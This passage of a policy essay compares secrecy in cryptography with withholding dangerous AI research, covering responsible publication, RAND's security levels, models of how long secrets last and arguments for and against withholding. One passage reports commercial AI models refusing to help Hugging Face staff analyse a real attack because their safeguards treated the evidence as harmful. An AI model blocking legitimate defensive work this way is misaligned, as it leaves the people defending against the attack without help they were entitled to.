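The researchers and their employer would make these decisions, so the approach is as voluntary as the NSA's review of cryptography papers was. Partnership on AI suggests that organisations review risky work internally, with a quick route for harmless papers so that researchers are not tempted to avoid the process. It has also proposed a pool of outside advisers bound by confidentiality agreements, who could include security experts, social scientists, people from affected communities and science fiction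 writers.

Partnership on AI gives an example of how reviewers could misjudge which parts of a dangerous result are safe to publish. An organisation withholds its full results but publishes the parts it considers safe. A student uses those parts to reverse-engineer the system and makes it public, after which nobody can recall it. André Schrottenloher's reconstruction of Google's circuits was similar, although his main clue came from an older paper.

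Reviewers could also be too strict, or strict for the wrong reasons. Partnership on AI warns that a company might protect its commercial secrets and call this responsible publication. Outside advisers could expose that, but only if the company consulted them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the embargo that Google DeepMind reportedly introduced on some papers is meant to prevent harm or to protect commercial secrets.

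Another proposal, "differential divulgation", comes from online discussions among people concerned about AI risk. It starts from a simple model of a race to build human-level AI, in which a team needs a certain number of key ideas before it can start building. If everyone publishes, many teams get the last idea at the same time, and none can slow down for safety without falling behind. A team that kept its ideas private would have a head start, which it could use to take precautions.

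In the first version, researchers who cared about safety would send their key ideas to a central authority they trusted, which would pass them to a chosen team. The authority's job would be extremely difficult, because it would have to recognise important ideas while they were still vague and decide which researchers needed to know about them. The later version leaves most decisions to the person who had the idea. They could post it where only selected forum members could read it, or publish it in the jargon of AI safety so that few people outside the field would understand it.

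If an author misjudged a reader, that reader could rewrite the idea in plain language and publish it elsewhere. The proposal accepts this risk partly because people who come for the technical ideas may stay and be persuaded by the arguments for safety. Restricted posts could work for a small group. Jargon, a clear case of security by obscurity, is much weaker protection because anyone can learn it or ask a language model to explain it.

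### Does secrecy assume lone geniuses?

Some AI safety researchers object that strict secrecy is based on the mistaken idea that a few brilliant people make the important discoveries, when in most fields thousands of people build on one another's work. They argue that a small circle of trusted experts is unlikely to produce most of the ideas that alignment needs, and would soon be overwhelmed by requests to judge what is safe to share. If new results had been restricted to the machine-learning experts of 2012, most of the people who later advanced the field could not have entered it. While safety researchers kept their work secret, researchers trying to make AI more powerful would continue to share theirs and progress faster.

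Defenders of secrecy reply that some ideas matter much more than others, whoever has them. A few compact ideas open up a field, and many competent people can then work out the consequences. Someone who stumbles on such an idea may have good reason to keep it secret, even if they don't think they are a genius. The favourite example is Claude Shannon's theory of information, since he worked out most of its central results himself and surprised nearly everyone.

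Critics answer that putting a theory to use often takes more effort than finding it, and that deep learning owed much of its success to more data and computing power while theory lagged behind. Some also think computers and encrypted communications would soon have led others to the same problem without Shannon. However, there is little sign that anyone else was close to his main theorems, whereas several groups were pursuing the transistor when Bell Labs invented it.

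The reply shows that secrecy can make sense without lone geniuses. How much time it gains depends largely on whether other people are already working on the problem. GCHQ kept its lead on public-key cryptography for six years because almost nobody else was working on it, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot announced similar reasoning models on the same day. If a dangerous AI design were based on today's methods, others would probably find it soon too. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which fewer people were working on, so its secrets might have lasted longer if the research had succeeded.

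### RAND's security levels

All these schemes require an organisation to keep a secret once it has decided to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how an organisation could protect algorithmic insights, which they define to include practical know-how as well as new ideas, but not raw data or public knowledge. They leave the laboratory to decide which insights deserve protection and from what kind of attacker, and describe the security it would probably need.

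The RAND team consulted 20 experts in AI and security, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and reviewed published cases of theft and espionage. The team identified 44 ways an insight could be leaked or stolen, including six that an earlier RAND study of model weights had not covered. The experts rated how feasible each would be for attackers of different strengths. They worried most about people, such as an employee who says too much at a conference or a former employee who remembers how something works. The ratings are a small group's judgements, so they are more useful for planning than for estimating how often thefts will succeed.

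Four properties affect how hard an insight is to keep secret:

- **Size.** One person can memorise a short idea, but a complex system is harder to carry away.
- **Access.** Every employee who needs the insight for their work is another person who could reveal it.
- **Medium.** Code, slides and people's memories each need different protection.
- **Observability.** A finished product may give the insight away.

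Two other factors affect how much an insight is worth to a rival. Transferability is how easily the insight works with other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Model weights are easier to protect because of their size. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights fill about 350 gigabytes, so a laboratory has some chance of noticing when somebody copies them. An insight as important as the transformer takes up far less space, so a laboratory cannot assume that its most important secrets will be the hardest to steal.

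The study sets out five security levels. Each includes the measures below it and assumes that the laboratory also protects its weights.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Basic monitoring for intruders |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Encrypted devices, staff training, and sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
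| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal secrecy labels, no personal devices for research, and monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and $10 million | Isolated networks, restrictions on travel and remote work, and review of publications and social media |
| 5 | A top state operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Vetted staff who work on the insight only at approved secure sites |

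Even for level 5, the study says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks of that kind.

The main principle at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person and computer has only the part they need. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 the laboratory names its compartments, lists who may enter each one and has them sign separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4 encryption and the operating system enforce the divisions, so a spy employed there should be able to reach only one area of the laboratory's research. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment may need its own equipment suppliers.

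Researchers would hardly notice the first two levels. At level 4 they might have to report personal relationships, take compulsory holidays so that colleagues could spot irregularities in their absence, and pass a security check when they left the building. At level 5 they could not work on the insight from home, would face tighter limits on travel and might have to live on site. A laboratory could need years to build suitable facilities, and might need the government's help.

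Compartments could also slow the research, because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas. At GCHQ, strict compartments would have made Clifford Cocks's mentor less likely to mention Ellis's problem to him.

The experts broadly agreed about levels 1 and 2. They also mostly agreed that the higher levels would give more protection and cost a great deal, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought shielded and soundproofed rooms were essential against foreign states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted it. A laboratory could use different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought thieves were more likely to want the weights.

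### A trick that fits in two sentences

These properties limit what a laboratory can withhold. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory discovers a training trick that cuts the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds: "Every hour, rank the training examples by how much the model's answers to them have changed. Train only on the top third."

| Property | The trick |
|---|---|
| Size | Two sentences, which anyone could remember |
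| Access | Forty engineers run the training and can read the code |
| Medium | Code, training records, messages and forty people's memories |
| Observability | The model's answers do not reveal the trick, but a low price might reveal the saving |
| Transferability | High, because it could work for many kinds of model |
| Shelf life | Probably short, because many laboratories are looking for better ways to select data |

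The laboratory could not usefully publish the general idea and withhold the details. A reader who knew that the trick was to select examples by how much the model's answers were changing would still have to work out things like how many examples to keep. But they could train a small model nine times, keeping between 10 and 90 per cent of the examples, and see which share worked best. Withholding the weights would not stop a rival from using the trick to train its own model either.

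In practice the laboratory would have to withhold both the idea and the recipe and publish only the existence result, that training can be done with a third as many operations. A government that had banned training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would then know to lower its limit to about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Rivals would know that the reduction was possible, but not whether it came from the data, the network's design or something else.

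Compartmentalisation could make the secret last longer. Three researchers could run the selection as an internal service that takes in all the training examples and returns a third of them. The other 37 engineers could use it without seeing the rule, though a curious one might work it out by studying which examples came back. Far fewer people could then give the trick away in conversation, but the laboratory could do nothing about a rival who thought of the same two-sentence rule.

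## How long withheld parts lasted, and who gained

Rivals who worked out the same idea for themselves have ended more of the secrets in these cases than leaks have.

| Case | Published | Withheld | Time until outsiders had it | Holder meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, 1970 | Nothing | The idea and the methods | 6 years 5 months for the idea, by rediscovery | GCHQ and allied agencies |
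| DES, 1974 | The complete cipher | The reasons for its design, including an attack | About 16 years, by rediscovery | IBM and the NSA |
| Davida's cipher device, 1978 | Possibly a technical report | The patent application | 8 weeks, until the government lifted its order | The inventor, his university and the government |
| Khufu and Khafre, 1989 | Nothing | Merkle's paper | Hours after an outsider heard of the ban, by a leak | Xerox and the paper's reviewers |
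| Skipjack, 1993 | Its purpose, and chips containing it | The algorithm | 5 years, by official release | The NSA and a few outside experts |
| PGP 5.0, 1997 | The source code on paper | The same code in electronic form | About 1,000 hours of work, by scanning | Users in the United States |
| GPT-2, 2019 | A paper and the smallest model | Full weights, code and data | 6 months, by retraining | OpenAI and its partners |
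| GPT-3, 2020 | Most of the method | Weights and code | 7 months for a rival company, about 2 years for downloadable weights | OpenAI |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Test scores | Weights and nearly all of the recipe | 9 months for a rival company, 16 months for downloadable weights | OpenAI |
| o1, 2024 | The general idea and two charts | Method, weights and raw reasoning | 4 months, by rediscovery | OpenAI |
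| Google's quantum attack, 2026 | Its cost, with a proof | The circuit | 2 months after the announcement, about a year after the discovery | Google and its co-authors |
| AI-found weaknesses, 2026 | Their existence | Which algorithms are weak, and why | Unknown in early December 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government |

The rows for OpenAI's models count from the announcement, so they understate how long those secrets lasted. Even so, the difference is large, with secrets lasting months for AI and years for the older ciphers. GCHQ and IBM kept their secrets longest, when few people outside government worked on such problems and nobody had told those few what to look for.

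The table can't include secrets that never came out. For example, at least one cryptographer withheld a paper at the NSA's request, and there is no public record of what it contained. Suppose that a hundred secrets last ten years on average, and that each surviving secret has the same chance of coming out in any month. After three years, about 26 will have come out, having lasted 17 months on average. An observer who counted only those would badly underestimate how long the other 74 will last. This is a particular problem for AI, where all the cases are less than eight years old.

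There is also a bias toward overestimating how long secrets lasted, because outsiders who discover a secret may keep it too. DeepMind, for example, kept Gopher to itself for a year. If Soviet cryptanalysts discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1980, the NSA's advantage over its main rival lasted six years, not sixteen.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A secret can last for years without protecting anybody. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether keeping one is worthwhile. Publishing a dangerous result helps people who want to misuse it, but it also helps people who want to prevent misuse. Which effect is larger depends mainly on three things:

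- **Counterfactual possession.** Attackers may be able to get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it or learning it from one another. So may defenders.
- **Ability to absorb and apply the knowledge.** Some publications contain everything a reader needs. Others are useless without money, equipment and further skills.
- **Whether a defence exists.** Publication helps defenders only if they can find an effective protection and get it to everyone who needs it.

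Publication makes the most difference to groups that are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". Which groups fall in it depends on which part of a discovery is published. A scientific insight is most useful to strong groups that narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones can write their own after reading the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. GPT-3 fits this pattern well, since DeepMind and Google didn't need its weights, but universities and small companies did.

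Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse, because everyone in a field can use it at once. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a good rule for people who share norms, but it gives a laboratory little guidance about rivals who ignore those norms.

Shevlane and Dafoe base their warning about borrowing norms from software security on how software flaws are found and fixed. Flaws in programs are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well know about one already. A company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from software security when it held back GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied the model, used the same field's norms to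 criticise the delay, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before they publish.

Disclosure norms from computer security can fit other fields badly, as happened with locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Owners could not fix their locks with a software update, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

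AI misuse can be even harder to defend against, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Automatic detection offers limited help. When Grover's developers used a detector to remove the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining fakes were harder to detect.

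Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases". They leave out benefits other than security, such as scientific progress, and they wrote in 2020 mainly about faked text and voices. Since OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, their framework is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for predicting harm.

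Their framework also helps to show that partial disclosure works best when attackers and defenders need different parts of a result. A bank preparing for the quantum attack Google designed needed the estimates of the computing resources it would take, while a thief would need the circuit. A government that limits large training runs needs to know how much computing power a new method saves, but not how to carry it out. Partial disclosure works badly when both sides need the same part. The designers of FEAL and Khafre, for example, could not protect their ciphers against differential cryptanalysis without knowing about it.

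### Faster progress and a closer race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that open research may both speed up the development of AI at or above human level and make the race between developers closer. He expected the effect on speed to be modest and thought the effect on the race mattered much more.

If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the leader. Suppose the leader finishes a powerful system but needs six months to build and test ways to control it. If a rival is three months behind, the leader cannot pause that long without losing its lead, perhaps to somebody less careful. It would face the same problem if the safe version of its system ran much more slowly than the unsafe one.

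Secrecy has not reliably given AI companies a lead of that length. Rivals matched OpenAI's models four to nine months after each announcement. The full leads were longer, but a company would have to use the time for safety work, and commercial pressure would push it to release the product instead.

Researchers also disagree about whether a close race is always more dangerous. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of how the Soviet Union obtained American atomic secrets, compares two mathematical models. In one, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a small lead increases the danger when competitors know about each other's progress. In the other, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a hostile competitor that is far behind may take extreme risks because it has no other chance of winning. A secret that widened the lead over such a competitor could therefore make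 an accident more likely. In both models, hostility between competitors increases risk.

Bostrom thought AI developers should be open about their goals and should share their safety methods when doing so revealed little else. He thought openness about what their systems can do had mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race between developers. Partial disclosure has the same difficulty whenever it reveals that something can be done.

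### How long a secret might last

A simple model, with rates invented for illustration, can show how an announcement changes the time a secret lasts. Outsiders can obtain the withheld part by rediscovering it, by inferring it from what the holder has published, or through a leak.

| Route | Yearly rate if nothing is announced | Yearly rate if the existence result is announced |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | 0.25 | 1 |
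| Inference from published work | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leak | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1.75** |
| **Average life of the secret** | **12 months** | **7 months** |

A yearly rate of 0.25 means a chance of about 2 per cent in any month. The secret ends as soon as one route succeeds, so the total rate, r, is the sum of the rates for each route. The secret lasts 1 / r years on average, and the chance that it survives for t years is e<sup>−rt</sup>. After an announcement, r is 1.75, so the average life is 1 / 1.75 = 0.57 years, or about seven months.

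The leak rate is high because, as Scher observes, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. A laboratory that halved this rate before announcing anything would extend the average time a secret lasts from 12 months to 16. After an announcement, halving the rate would extend it only from seven months to eight, because rivals would usually rediscover the result before it leaked. The strictest security in RAND's scheme would therefore help a laboratory less if it had already told its rivals what to look for.

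The model assumes constant rates, which are rare. Differential cryptanalysis remained unknown to the public for about fourteen years, and then several researchers arrived at it within two years. The model also treats the three routes as independent, although they can reinforce one another.

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic bomb project with deliberate omissions. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet engineers used the report as a primer and a checklist of problems to solve, and spies supplied some of what it left out. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but those who did passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

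The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of an American design, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that without spying, the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the stolen material saved much time, because Soviet scientists checked it so laboriously, but he accepts that it removed much uncertainty. It seems plausible that spying saved two to three years, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. On both historians' views, rivals can get more from an official summary and a leak together than from just one of them.

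### Why computing power matters more than the secret

The model's most serious omission is computing power. It describes when an outsider learns the recipe, but not when the outsider can use it. Even running finished weights can require a great deal of equipment. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the company recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Training such a model takes far more.

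Withholding a recipe might delay a rival state by only a few months, because the state would probably have the chips, skilled researchers and spies. It would make no difference to a small group without enough chips, which could not build the system anyway. Secrecy can stop a small group only when the group could afford to build the design but could not discover it.

That situation could become common if training gets cheaper, but cheaper training also lets outsiders try many more ideas. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 succeeded partly because they could afford an attempt. Secrets about cheap designs may therefore be the most valuable, but also among the hardest to keep.

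### Fewer holders, or a different order of holders

Withholding a recipe can reduce how many groups can build a system, or it can only delay them. Suppose one laboratory discovers a dangerous design. Three large rivals would need up to a year to work it out, and another 200 small groups could follow the recipe but not discover it.

| | Able to build it after a year if the recipe is public | Able to build it after a year if the recipe is secret |
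|---|---|---|
| Cheap design that small groups can afford | 204 | 4 |
| Expensive design that only the laboratory and its large rivals can afford | 4 | 4 |

Secrecy keeps the cheap design from spreading to 200 groups, but with the expensive one it only gives the laboratory a head start over three rivals. Measuring success by the laboratory's lead would give the same result for both.

The reduction from 204 to 4 also lasts only while all four holders keep quiet. When DeepSeek published its method for training R1, students could use it within days. A laboratory has no control over a rival that discovers the same thing and gains from publishing it.

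Withholding GPT-3's weights reduced the number of holders for about two years. Withholding the methods behind GPT-4 and o1 seems mainly to have affected the order in which large companies acquired them, though it may also have delayed smaller groups. Google's secret circuit probably did even less to restrict knowledge of the attack. In April 2026, before anybody had reconstructed it, researchers supported by China's National Natural Science Foundation published their own work on the same problem, *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* cites later designs by outsiders for the full attack that need 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates, less than half as many as Google's faster version.

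### The best case for withholding

Even a change in the order of holders can be valuable if defenders use the extra time. With the invented rates above, these are the chances that a secret lasts long enough for them to finish:

| Time defenders need | Existence result not announced | Existence result announced |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 42% |
| 1 year | 37% | 17% |
| 4 years | 2% | 0.1% |

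The figures are better without an announcement, but defenders who have heard nothing will not start work. A holder can partly avoid this by privately telling a few important defenders first, though each of them might leak the information.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first about the encryption weaknesses their models found, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Keeping the details secret for another six months could help the two companies a great deal, since they plan to replace their own encryption by mid-2027. Most other organisations would still be exposed when the secrecy ended. American and British authorities aim to upgrade encryption more widely by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

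The speed of defenders matters more than the planned length of the delay. Commey gives an example in which attackers need three months on average to obtain a substitute for a withheld model, while defenders with early access need two years to put protections in place. With a one-year head start, the defenders finish first only 11 per cent of the time. An unlimited head start would raise that only to one in nine, or about 11.1 per cent, because attackers would usually obtain a substitute before the protections were ready.

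It is less obvious how defenders would use the time gained by withholding part of a dangerous AI design. A government could lower its limit on training runs, and laboratories could tighten security or test ways of controlling the system. The argument for delay is much stronger when the holder of the design can say who must do what and how long it will take.

### The best case against withholding

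A laboratory that keeps its work secret loses outside criticism, and this probably harms safety more than performance. Bostrom points out that developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capability. A weak system quickly fails its tests, while a dangerous flaw may not show until much later. Vetted reviewers can replace some of the lost scrutiny, but they may miss what a larger and less predictable group would find. The IBM team apparently missed linear cryptanalysis even though the NSA reviewed its work.

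Secrecy also concentrates power. Bostrom thought a single company or small group was more likely to gain a large advantage from a secret breakthrough than from owning most of the world's computers. If algorithms were open, influence over AI would depend more on computing power, which many countries and companies already have and governments can partly control. This would favour those that are already rich and powerful, but it would prevent one laboratory from gaining control through a secret discovery.

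The holder is also a poor judge of what to withhold, because its interests can differ from the public's. Commey observes that a company profits from restricting access whether or not the restriction protects anyone. It may also publish too much if openness hurts a competitor and other people suffer the harm.

Restrictions can delay defenders as well as attackers. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused because their safeguards treated the evidence as harmful. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own equipment, to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. This case concerns restrictions on use rather than withheld design details, and Commey cautions that it was not a controlled comparison.

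Announcing a danger without the details can itself do harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled the markets. Those who withhold details may also keep them secret long after the reason for doing so has gone. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, warns that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast".

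Commey tried to weigh many of these considerations in a model with four policies, ranging from restricted access to releasing weights with few safeguards. He ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and every policy came out best in some of them. Restricted access did so in 18 per cent, but that share fell to 8 per cent when he narrowed the range of assumptions and rose to 32 per cent when he widened it. The results favour neither side and mainly show how much the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how quickly attackers find substitutes.

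### Where cryptography and AI differ

The publication wars are an imperfect guide to AI for at least four reasons:

- **Cost of building.** Anyone with an ordinary computer could run a published cipher, whereas a leading AI model needs many expensive chips. Governments can therefore restrict hardware as well as information, but a new design can weaken those restrictions. After the Second World War, the Western allies tried to slow the Soviet bomb by buying up high-quality uranium ore. Spies gave the Soviet Union a plutonium design that it could use with poorer ore. A leaked training method that needed fewer or older chips could undermine chip controls in much the same way.
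- **Availability of a patch.** People can replace a broken cipher, even if it takes years. There may be no equivalent for a dangerous AI system, so publishing its design would give defenders less to work with. A delay would also be worth less to them unless they had some other protection to prepare.
- **Number of researchers.** Far more people study AI today than studied cryptography around 1980, so an AI secret has many more chances of rediscovery.
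- **AI that speeds up rediscovery.** GCHQ's rivals had to find its methods by hand. AI agents can now test thousands of variations on an idea, as they did in the contest to improve Google's quantum circuit. If they doubled the rediscovery rate after an announcement from 1 to 2, the average secret in the model would last a little over four months instead of seven. AI is changing cryptography too, so secrets that lasted six or sixteen years in the past would probably not last as long now.
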